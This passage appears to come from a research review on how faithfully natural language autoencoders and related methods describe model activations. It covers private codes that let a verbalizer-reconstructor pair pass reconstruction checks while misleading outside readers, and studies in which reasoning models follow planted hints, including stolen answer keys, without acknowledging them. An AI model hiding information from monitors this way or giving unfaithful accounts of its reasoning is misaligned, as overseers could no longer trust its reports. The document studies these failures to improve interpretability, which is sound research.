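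### Rewording the whole description

If the model that writes the descriptions and the reconstructor had developed a hidden code, changes that preserve a description's meaning should disrupt that code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the bullet points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. Each change lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The reconstructor doesn't seem to depend much on the order of the points or on particular English words.

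The FVE also fell substantially when the explanation was rewritten for coherence, which removed claims that contradicted each other, and when it was summarized in two or three sentences. The drop in FVE may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count this as clear evidence of a code, because both changes remove information. That seems enough to explain the drop for the summary.

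The coherence rewrite is harder to dismiss. A person would expect removing contradictory claims to improve a description, but it makes the reconstructor do worse. Perhaps several incompatible guesses around the truth, like the three wrong surnames, locate an activation better than one guess would. An outside reader might be able to use them in the same way, in which case they are an odd way of writing rather than a code. Giving the original and the rewrite to an independent judge would help settle this.

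These tests also can't detect the kind of private code Dingeto found, in which a false claim serves as a signal. "James has red shoes on" or a French translation will probably signal a large total just as well as "James wears red shoes". Detecting such a code requires an edit that changes what the claim asserts.

### Deleting one claim at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims that could be checked against the text. Haiku judged whether each claim was true and, if not, whether it was at least related to the text. The researchers then deleted one claim at a time and measured the error again.

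False claims had a lower average load than true ones, but false claims related to the text had a higher average load than unrelated ones. For example, one description said that a text on Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text did not mention them, but the claim points to the right country, period and kind of document. Both differences are too noisy to use for verifying a single claim, and some of Haiku's judgements were wrong.

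The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to fall, as one might if true claims help more with reconstruction. A possible reason is that a false but related claim still helps a little. Training would then remove it only if the verbalizer could use the same space for something more helpful, and a precise true detail may be hard to read from the activation.

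### Themes, details and repetition

Broad claims are much more reliable than narrow ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA:

| Kind of claim | Example | True |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

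Some of this gap is inevitable, since a vague statement can be true in more ways than a specific one. The gap still matters in practice, because the details make a description sound as if somebody had looked inside the model.

Repetition also helps identify which claims to trust. The researchers ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They therefore read descriptions for themes and recurring points, and put little trust in a detail that appears only once.

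Repetition across tokens may be weaker evidence for a claim than it seems. A text's theme stays the same from one token to the next, so claims about the theme recur more often, and they also tend to be true. Testing whether repetition is informative in itself would require comparing recurring and isolated claims of the same specificity. Neighbouring tokens also don't provide independent evidence, because the same verbalizer describes all of them and may repeat the same mistake.

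All these checks concern the text the target was reading. For claims about what the model believes or intends, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods, including steering the model with edited descriptions.

### Deleting single words

*NLA Audit bench*, a dataset of descriptions for versions of Llama 3.3 70B, records how much removing each word changes the reconstruction error. *nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b* explains that the researcher measured this by removing each word in turn and rerunning the reconstructor. The dataset also lists smaller sets of words from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation almost as well as from the full description.

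In one prompt, the model must complete a sentence beginning "My real purpose is". At the word "is", the full description gives an error of 0.432, even though it misquotes the sentence as "My true purpose is", which keeps the meaning. Removing the word "text" lowers the error to 0.419, so that word has a negative load. A set of 21 words, including "fill-in-the-blank", "purpose", "incomplete" and "revealing", gives an error of 0.472. Descriptions in the dataset have at least 61 words, so roughly two thirds or more of this one can be removed with a fairly small increase in error.

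Removing a single word from the description usually changes the reconstruction error very little. For the activation at the word "Complete", the full description gives an error of 0.162. Removing "Technical" adds about 0.0002, and removing "chat" adds about 0.002. These increases may be small because other words in the description repeat the same content.

Load is also hard to interpret when the reconstruction is poor. At the marker that closes the user's turn, the description includes the phrase "dragon-themed channel" and gives an error of 1.159, while the single word "fragment" gives 1.245. Hardly any word can have a high load there, because the whole description improves the reconstruction so little.

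At the word "assistant", in the label that opens the model's turn, the full description gives an error of 0.894. One expression from it, the email address "assistant@uber.com", gives 0.981 by itself. As far as the tokens in the dataset show, the prompt contains no such address, but the expression includes the word the model was processing. If the reconstructor relies heavily on the current token, even an absurd claim can help the reconstruction by naming that token.

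### The last paragraph or the first sentence

An independent test of Anthropic's released NLA for Gemma 3 12B suggests that the reconstructor relies heavily on the current token. The test covered 20,000 random tokens from ordinary text and 20,000 from chats. Nearly all the descriptions that the tester read had three paragraphs, each a sentence or two long. The first describes the type of document, the second quotes and explains some of the context, and the third describes the final token and what should follow it. Removing the third paragraph increased the reconstruction error far more than removing the first two together.

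The experiment tests both deletion and retention, because removing the first two paragraphs leaves only the third. The reconstruction depends heavily on the third paragraph, which is nearly enough by itself. Replacing a paragraph with one from another description consistently made the reconstruction worse than leaving its place empty.

In the chat sample, tokens that contain a whole word were easier to reconstruct than spaces and punctuation marks. The tester's explanation is that a word such as "rhythmic" gives a lot of information about what the model is processing, while a space can occur anywhere. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* adds evidence from a different target model, Qwen2.5-7B. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraphs of Claude's summaries reached an FVE of 0.67 with fewer training steps than one that used the full summaries, which reached 0.70.

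This is a little disappointing for someone who wants to know what a model is computing, because the most important paragraph for the reconstructor is partly about a token that anyone can see in the text. The paragraph also contains guesses about the next words, which may reflect something the model has computed, such as a planned rhyme. The test removed the whole paragraph, so it can't separate the two. The result may also explain part of the difference in load between true and false claims. The final token is easy to name correctly, so claims about it are probably true more often than most, and they would have a high load whether or not truth in general helps the reconstructor.

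*NLA thought Anchors*, a study of Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic, seems to contradict this. Kinoshita applied the ideas of *Thought Anchors* to descriptions of activations from 1,319 grade-school problems, taken at the marker just before the model's final answer and at the first digit of the answer. For each activation, Kinoshita sampled 40 descriptions, split them into sentences (about three per description) and estimated how much each sentence affected the quality of the reconstruction and whether the description contained the final answer. The first sentence had the greatest effect on both. When the model had got the problem wrong, the sentences differed less in importance.

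The targets differ, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the conflict, given how well last paragraphs alone describe Qwen's activations. Kinoshita's own data also suggest that the end of a description is more informative than the start. In seven descriptions of one activation, the reconstructor's average error was 0.78 for the first sentence and 0.34 for the last, with each sentence apparently read in isolation. The first sentences were generic, such as "Structured math problem format with labeled steps", which fits almost any problem in the set, while the last ones described the final token and the number that should follow.

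The method explains this better. Resampling, unlike deletion, also measures a sentence's influence on everything the verbalizer writes after it. This favors an opening sentence, which can influence the rest of the description, over a closing sentence, which has nothing after it. Plans in reasoning traces score higher than calculations for a similar reason. The first sentence can therefore have the largest effect on what the verbalizer writes while the last paragraph has the largest effect on the reconstructor's output.

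The resampling result also has weaknesses. The seven opening sentences are so similar that few of the 40 samples may have differed enough to serve as replacements. The check for whether a description contains the answer can also give false positives. For the activation above, the right answer is 3, and a sentence with "3 + 8 + 5 = 16" counts as containing it.

Token position may also contribute. The Gemma test sampled tokens at random from all kinds of text, whereas Kinoshita looked at two places in solutions that share a format and got different results at each. At the marker, removing the final answer from a description hurt reconstruction more when the model had solved the problem correctly than when it had not. At the digit, this made no difference, perhaps because the answer had already begun to appear in the text. Sentences also rebuilt the marker's activation much better for correct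 answers than for wrong ones, with an average cosine of 0.604 against 0.416. Problems that a model gets wrong tend to be harder, so the difficulty of the problem, rather than the wrong answer, may be what makes the activation hard to describe.

Training also affects where the important information appears in a description. Claude's instructions for the warm start put the description of the final token last, and the verbalizers have kept it there. *NLA v3*, another NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, was trained with descriptions cut off at random after 1 to 120 tokens. Because these cutoffs often remove information left until the end, its verbalizer learned to put the important part in the first lines.

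## Flipping claims and planting false ones in activation descriptions

Suppose a description mentions a Korean historical figure called Jungjong. Deleting that claim takes away the name, but it also takes away a hint that the text concerns Korea, history and a person. To find out whether the reconstructor uses the name itself, a researcher has to change the name and leave everything else alone. Dingeto made such flips for 1,517 specific claims in descriptions by the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The *grounding* of a claim is the score that the description loses when the researcher flips it:

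grounding(c) = r(z) − r(z with c flipped)

Here z is the description, and r measures how well the rebuilt activation matches the original:

r = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine between rebuilt activations and the activations of other texts. A description of the wrong text would therefore score about 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

### About two claims in a hundred

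On ordinary web text, the descriptions scored 0.84. A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. All three thresholds are above the noise, since flips that carried no signal rarely moved the score by more than 0.017. Replacing nearly any specific fact with a false one would therefore hardly have changed the score.

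The main reason seems to be that the activation doesn't contain most of these facts. Dingeto trained linear probes, which are simple decoders, to read the content of the text from the activation. On a scale where 0% is chance, the probes reached about 6% for specific facts and 18% for the gist. Probes on neighbouring layers gave much the same result for specific facts. A verbalizer that has learned to give details will still give them when the activation lacks them, so those details are guesses.

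Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In one control, a related test recovered a topic only 28% of the time, even though the activation certainly encoded it. Repetition may also hide some grounding. The last paragraph of a description in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) contains "the awareness of" four times. Flipping one copy leaves three for the reconstructor to use. Similarly, if two sentences state a total, deleting one leaves the other.

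The low figure is compatible with the finding by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, because deleting a claim removes its theme along with its details, while flipping it leaves the theme in place. The reconstructor may well use the mention of a Korean king but not his identity.

### Edits that change too much

A flip measures grounding only if it changes a single claim. Changing "a Korean historical figure named Jungjong" to "a Korean historical figure named Sejong" is valid because only the name changes. Changing the original to "a French novelist named Balzac" also changes the country and profession, so the score would fall even if the reconstructor had never used the name.

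Dingeto compared two language models as editors. A closed model made valid edits 68.4% of the time, and the open model Gemma-4-12B did so 99.3% of the time. Most invalid edits were too large, and they inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. An inflation of that size would turn 2% into 14%, and a reader might conclude that the details matter a fair amount. In an earlier version of Dingeto's work, about a third of the flips in one experiment were contaminated in the same way, and Dingeto withdrew the results that depended on them.

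Another test, which needs no editor, replaces the words of a claim with neutral filler and scores the description again. Its results agreed almost perfectly with those of the valid flips, so researchers could use it to check every claim as an NLA produces it.

### What survives rewording

Dingeto also altered whole descriptions and measured how much of the score remained:

| Change to the description | Score | Share of the original score |
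|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The score survives paraphrasing but disappears when the content words are removed, which suggests that the pair does not communicate through exact wording. The flips suggest that few individual details matter, so Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the description.

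The row for shuffled words shows a loss of nearly two thirds of the score, even though shuffling keeps every topic word and a reader could still tell that the text is about Korean history. Part of the loss may come from the strangeness of shuffled text, and part probably comes from the fact that a shuffled description no longer shows which of its words was the final token the model read. "Gist" therefore has to cover more than the topic, and seems to include the kind of text and the point it has reached.

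### Mia, the forest and the compass

With real text, nobody knows exactly what an activation contains. Dingeto therefore built a small artificial world and trained a tiny language model on 120,000 stories from it. Each story fills five slots in a fixed template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point after the first three slots, so it cannot contain information about the last two. An NLA learned to describe these activations in a sentence that fills all five slots.

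In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The description scored 0.94, although four of its five claims were false:

| Slot | Story | Description | Score lost when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The one true claim has almost no load, while three of the false ones have a good deal. The most striking is "paint", which cannot be a report of the activity because the activity hadn't happened yet. A person would learn from the description that Mia paints at a market, but the reconstructor uses the word to recover some other information about the activation.

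Such private codes appeared in all five standard training runs, three with these stories and two with marketplace scenes. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points.

A false word with a high load might still reflect a convention that other readers share. To test this, Dingeto trained an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. With the new reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the slots with codes fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their grounding, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse overall. The result was much the same when the new reconstructor was trained on sentences with different phrasing and slot order.

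The experiment's design probably encourages codes. The verbalizer learned from complete descriptions of the stories, so it always names an activity and an ending, and it has no truthful way to choose them. Through training, these words can then come to encode anything that raises the score. A verbalizer that writes freely could use the space for something true instead. It also has far more ways to express a fact than a template with 8 to 20 words per slot allows.

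### Looking for codes in released NLAs

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that codes of this kind can go undetected by every test based on reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "forest" and "market" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but an outside reader gets the place wrong. The score therefore can't show whether the words have their ordinary meaning.

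Swapping in another model's reconstructor can reveal the difference, and the same paper reports this test on the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A reconstructor turned a description, one true account of the conversation and up to eight false ones into activations, then ranked the accounts by how close their activations were to the description's. The results are scored on a scale where 0% is the reconstructor's result with a description of another conversation and 100% is a perfect ranking. With Qwen's descriptions, Qwen's own reconstructor scored 17.8% and Gemma's scored 18.1%, so sharing a training history with the verbalizer gave no advantage.

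The results for Gemma's descriptions were less clear. Gemma's own reconstructor did 12.2 points better than Qwen's, but 18.0 points worse once a paraphrase replaced the true account. The paper interprets the first difference as a sign of some private conventions but doesn't explain the reversal. Even the best of these reconstructors gained very little, so the test would probably miss a weak code.

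The findings on hidden encoding conflict less than they seem to, because the clear codes come from tiny models with a rigid template. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden encoding in Claude Opus 4.6's NLA, and Dingeto's paraphrases of Qwen descriptions point the same way. Neither set of paraphrases would detect a code that uses false claims as signals. But if only about 2% of the specific claims in Qwen's descriptions are grounded, few of them can be serving as such signals individually. Many words could still carry a signal together, with each contributing a little.

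### Training the model under study

Dingeto first tried to fix the verbalizer by rewarding it for grounded claims. The reward went up, but the separate audit showed no improvement. At the threshold of 0.05, the share of grounded claims was 2.1% before and 2.0% or 2.5% after, depending on the method. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

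Another attempt trained the target model in the artificial world to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. This made matters worse because a reconstruction lacks whatever the reconstructor failed to recover, and an activation that moves towards it loses that content too. Even newly trained probes could no longer find the lost content.

The method that worked, RECAP (short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), trains the target model to keep chosen facts easy to read. Simple linear predictors look at one of its layers and try to recover the facts, and the model and the predictors learn together to reduce a combined loss:

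loss = ordinary language-modelling loss + w × error of the predictors

The weight w controls how much the predictors matter. In the artificial world, the chosen facts became fully readable in all five runs, and the model still predicted text almost as well. New NLAs then stated those facts correctly nearly every time and developed no codes. For the story above, the description correctly gave Mia, the forest and the compass, and flipping any one of them lowered the score by about a third of a point. The ending was still wrong, and flipping it did not lower the score.

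A real language model gave weaker results. Dingeto continued training Pythia-160M, a small open model, with predictors for whether each of 64 common words had occurred recently. This added about 0.010 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) to its prediction loss, an increase indistinguishable from zero. The words in new descriptions were then correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. The share of grounded claims still exceeded the share of true ones by 33 percentage points, down from 42.

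Probes did better than the descriptions. A new probe ranked a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it; guessing would give 50%. Dingeto then simulated lying by replacing a true word with whichever false one lowered the reconstruction score least. This avoided about 87% of the usual drop in the score, making the score nearly useless for catching the lie. The probe still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but did no better than guessing without it.

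RECAP helps only with facts chosen in advance; for other words, the probe did no better with it than without it. Keeping 512 words readable instead of 64 raised the prediction loss by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. When training continued without the predictors, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, although using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. A readable fact may also not affect the model's behaviour. In one test, replacing the activation barely changed what the model did, and Dingeto accepts that RECAP certifies only what an activation stores, not whether the model uses it.

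RECAP also requires correct labels, which may be the greatest obstacle. A program can check whether "river" occurred in the last 64 tokens, but no such check exists for many of the things people most want to know, such as whether a model intends to deceive its user. Because RECAP changes the target model, it also cannot explain a finished model as it stands.

### Rewarding true descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing kept the target model, Qwen3-8B, unchanged and rewarded the verbalizer for accuracy. After 500 training steps, they added 50 more in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared descriptions with the text and with four continuations that the target model might write. True, specific claims raised the reward and false ones lowered it. The descriptions became substantially more accurate. Most other measures did not get worse, but the verbalizer became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers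 had artificially added to the activations.

When the researchers penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about an event held by Cornell's Korean Language Program, the ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola, while the NLA with the penalty wrote "likely university setting", which is safer but not very informative. With the short extra phase, vagueness rose only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale.

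This reward can teach a verbalizer to describe the text more accurately without making it better at describing the model, because the judge sees what the model read and what it might write next, but not the processing in between. Lek and colleagues warn that such supervision would bias descriptions away from what the activation alone can reveal. Their method trains the reconstructor to remove noise and doesn't use the text this way. It lowered the share of unsupported claims from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma-3-12B and from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

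### Carthage must be destroyed

Training might also correct falsehoods that were present from the start. Anthropic's training method starts from summaries in which Claude only guesses at what the target model is processing. In 2026, researchers on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, reported an experiment in which they tampered with these guesses. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. Apart from using 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, they changed only the summaries.

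One experiment added the same sentence to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The Roman senator Cato is said to have ended his speeches this way, and the sentence presumably describes nothing in Qwen's activations. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Fewer than 100 steps into joint training, about 12% of the total, the sentence had disappeared from every description.

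This is because of how the descriptions are scored. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help to tell them apart, and descriptions in this experiment could be at most 150 tokens long, so anything informative is a better use of the space.

The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its summaries in a way that would be hard to remove. One summary compared a pattern in a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps of joint training, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 in 1,000 did, and those mentions contained no praise. The example the researchers give refers to Carthage College.

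This is reassuring about irrelevant material, but Carthage is an easy case. A bias that varied with the text would be harder to remove. For example, if Claude called every political text dishonest, the word "dishonest" would help the reconstructor identify the text as political, so training would tend to keep it.

### Starting from false summaries

The next experiment planted falsehoods that did vary with the text. The researchers asked Claude to identify each text's important features and then state related nonsense that was entirely false. One text advertised a workshop on a Latin American textile craft and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude's summary falsely said the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages but correctly gave "wheat" as the final word.

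Before joint training, the reconstructor's fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.33 when reading these summaries, compared with 0.61 for ordinary summaries. Joint training closed almost all of the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the descriptions of 1,000 new texts and gave partial credit for claims that were partly true of the text.

| Summaries used for the warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
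|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuild activations almost equally well, so a user could not tell from the FVE which one they had. But claims from the ordinary NLA are about eleven times as likely to be true. Joint training made the false descriptions slightly more accurate and the ordinary ones much less accurate.

The researchers suggest two explanations for the high FVE, and both could be right. Claude nearly always quoted the final words correctly, and these may be almost enough to produce a high FVE by themselves, since the NLA whose warm start used only last paragraphs reached 0.67. The false claims may also have followed a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood for recipes and another for legal texts, a reconstructor can learn to infer the text from the falsehood.

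If the second explanation is right, the false NLA is a rough practical example of the forest and market swap. Its claims carry information for a reader that knows the pattern and mislead everyone else. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, but two further tests could. One is to remove the final-token paragraph from the finished descriptions and compare how much FVE each NLA keeps. The other is to train an independent reconstructor on ordinary summaries and test it on the false descriptions.

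### Quoting instead of describing

Prompted by a reader's question, a follow-up experiment used quotations instead of summaries in the warm start, teaching the verbalizer to write out the last 64 tokens of the text. The verbalizer was bad at this, and after the warm start the pair had an FVE of 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new ordinary NLA. After joint training both reached about 0.67. This was a quick experiment, and its author had little confidence in the details.

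The finished NLA imitated the text rather than quoting it. For a passage by Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, which broke off at "it will be better for", it wrote old-fashioned prose about friendship that ended with the same words. The theme was wrong, but the tone and the ending were right. A summary, a false summary, a closing paragraph and an imitation can all lead to a similar FVE, so there is little reason to think that a good FVE identifies the true description.

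When the reconstructor received the exact last 64 tokens, its FVE was 0.81, higher than that of any trained pair in these experiments. A model's activation depends heavily on what it has just read, so an accurate quotation scores very well, although it tells a person nothing they couldn't see in the text. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar for Qwen3-8B, where a reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text reached 0.64. One of their NLAs, which received activations from 12 positions, reached about 0.8 and copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version.

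These results cast doubt on one of Dingeto's controls. The released reconstructor scored 0.84 with descriptions from its paired model but only 0.27 with the original text, and Dingeto infers that the descriptions contain much more than a restatement of the input. But that reconstructor was trained on descriptions, not raw text, and another one trained on quotations did very well with them. The two reconstructors' scores are on different scales, but a lack of training on raw text could explain much more of the gap between 0.84 and 0.27 than Dingeto allows.

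### Does training make descriptions less accurate?

Four groups have followed the accuracy of claims during joint training, with conflicting results:

| Source | Target models | Claims counted as wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Three Claude models | False of the text | Error rate roughly flat |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | False of the text or unsupported by it | More errors |
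| Alignment Forum experiments | Qwen2.5-7B | False of the text, with partial credit | True claims fell from 21% to 7.6% |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B | False of the text, leaving out predictions | Accuracy improved over the first 100 steps |

Differences in judging explain some of the disagreement. Lek and colleagues count a correct guess about the next sentence as an error if the text doesn't support it, while Bazzani and Mossing leave such guesses out. If training leads a verbalizer to make more predictions, the error count will rise under the first method but not the second. The groups also did not all use the same judge.

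The size of the target model may explain why some NLAs are much less accurate than others. Of the four released NLAs that Lek and colleagues judged, the one for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, made the most unsupported claims. But size doesn't by itself explain why accuracy falls during training in one model and stays flat in another.

A change in the mix of claims could produce such a fall. Suppose claims about themes are right 64% of the time and claims about details 24% of the time, as in Opus 4.6's NLA. A verbalizer that writes equal numbers of each will be right 44% of the time. If training shifts it to one theme for every four details, the figure drops to 32%, although neither kind of claim has become less reliable. Bazzani and Mossing's vague descriptions show the opposite shift, with fewer false claims but also less information.

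The training set-ups also differ. The Alignment Forum experiments used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration for Qwen and limited descriptions to 150 tokens, while the Claude NLAs produce about 500. In a short description, a true claim that doesn't help reconstruction takes up space that a more useful claim could fill, so training may remove it sooner. Opus 4.6's NLA also finished with a lower FVE, about 0.61. If accuracy falls as reconstruction improves, as Lek and colleagues found, its training may have stopped before accuracy fell much, although FVE is hard to compare between target models.

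Researchers could test most of these explanations with existing NLAs if they kept copies from different stages of training. They would need to apply the same judge and definition of error to all of them, and to report themes, details and predictions separately.

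## Checking explanations against facts established by other means

Every test so far that edits an explanation starts from its words, so it cannot reveal a cause the explanation never mentions. To catch an omission, researchers must already know what the explanation should contain. The easiest way is to plant the cause themselves, as Atanasova and colleagues did when they inserted single words into a model's input.

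### Planting a hint in the question

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing cues that favoured one answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The cues swayed the models, but the reasoning traces did not mention them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

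*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with a hint towards a wrong answer. A hint counts as influential if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. The score is the share of these cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases such as "professor", and three other models judged only the traces where it found none.

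| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged (Sonnet) | Acknowledged (phrase search first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key contains this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

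The professor's row shows that the acknowledgement rate depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. Nearly every trace mentions the professor, but a trace can do so and then give other grounds for the professor's answer. The phrase search counts such a trace as an acknowledgement, and the Sonnet judge may not. The choice of method also changes which models look honest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by phrase search, at 98.9%, and seventh by the Sonnet judge, at 68.3%.

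According to the Sonnet judge, overall rates for each model ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its figure in the 2025 study. Young's hints were blunter, which probably made them harder to leave unmentioned. The judging and the model version may also have differed, so none of these percentages should be read as a fixed property of a model.

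Some of the answers counted as influenced may not have been, since a model can switch to the hinted answer for unrelated reasons and would then have nothing to acknowledge. A sixth kind of hint, which only moved the target answer to position A and added no text, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Under that hint, 186 of 5,976 answers switched to the target. If as many switched by chance under the "earlier conversation" hint, they would make up over a quarter of its 650 cases, and the true acknowledgement rate would be closer to 50% than to 35.5%.

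Most users read the final answer rather than the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for phrases about the hint in 10,506 cases where the hint had influenced the model. The hint appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. Young found the same kind of gap and suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. Part of the gap may instead exist because the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that is little more than a letter gives no reasons.

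Models also leave out causes that appear in their own reasoning traces. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting reasons into a trace, such as a reason to leave Lincoln out of the answer. The insertions reliably changed the output, so they had a high load, but the models seldom disclosed them. When the inserted reason was extreme, Qwen3-235B disclosed it only 17.9% of the time.

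### Asking the question backwards

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might be more open about ordinary influences on its answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for omissions without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where answering no to both is a contradiction.

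Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered no. It gave that second answer in 126 of 200 attempts. Either argument looks acceptable alone, but a model that really applied the first would have answered yes to the second question.

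Contradictions can also come from ignorance, so Arcuschin and colleagues set three conditions for calling a pair unfaithful. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that whole group of questions, such as those about which book is shorter, had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often had to go against that lean.

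Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% met these conditions for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The rates were much lower for models that reason at length, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these models are now old. In some failures, the model changed its facts instead of its argument, giving a film different release dates depending on which way round the question was asked.

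Arcuschin and colleagues think the models lean towards an answer first and then find reasons for it. But the wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then determine the answer. In that case, each trace would accurately describe how the model reached its answer, even though its recall was unreliable. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that a model's activations partly encode the lean before the reasoning begins. This makes their explanation more likely for the pairs as a group, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct for any one pair.

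A rate of 0.04% does not mean that the other traces are faithful. A model with accurate information about where both places are will answer both questions correctly, even if the steps it writes have nothing to do with how it produced the answers. The test detects unfaithful reasoning only when it leads to contradictory answers, which better models give less often.

### Answering from the text alone

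An activation description might reveal a cause that the trace leaves out, but only if it contains information a reader could not get from the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) therefore compared description methods with a model that received only the text, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

They tested two methods older than the NLA. Patchscopes places an activation in a model's processing of a new prompt, usually without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. The task was to supply facts about something in the input, such as the currency of a country. These are the average scores over six kinds of fact, where 1 is perfect:

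| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Access to the activations gave no advantage. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to recover the input text from Llama's activations, then gave the recovered text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also averaged 0.64. LIT could therefore get its score by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge. The result doesn't prove that LIT works this way, but LIT's score on this task can't rule it out.

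When the describing model had learned facts that the target model had not, its answers often reflected those facts. This is the more worrying result, because a reader would assume the target had learned them.

The problem also affects *activation oracles*, models trained to answer a researcher's questions about activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli et al., 2026) calls it *text inversion*. About 600,000 of an oracle's roughly one million training examples involve naming words near the activation, so an oracle that reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic may only have recovered that phrase from the preceding line.

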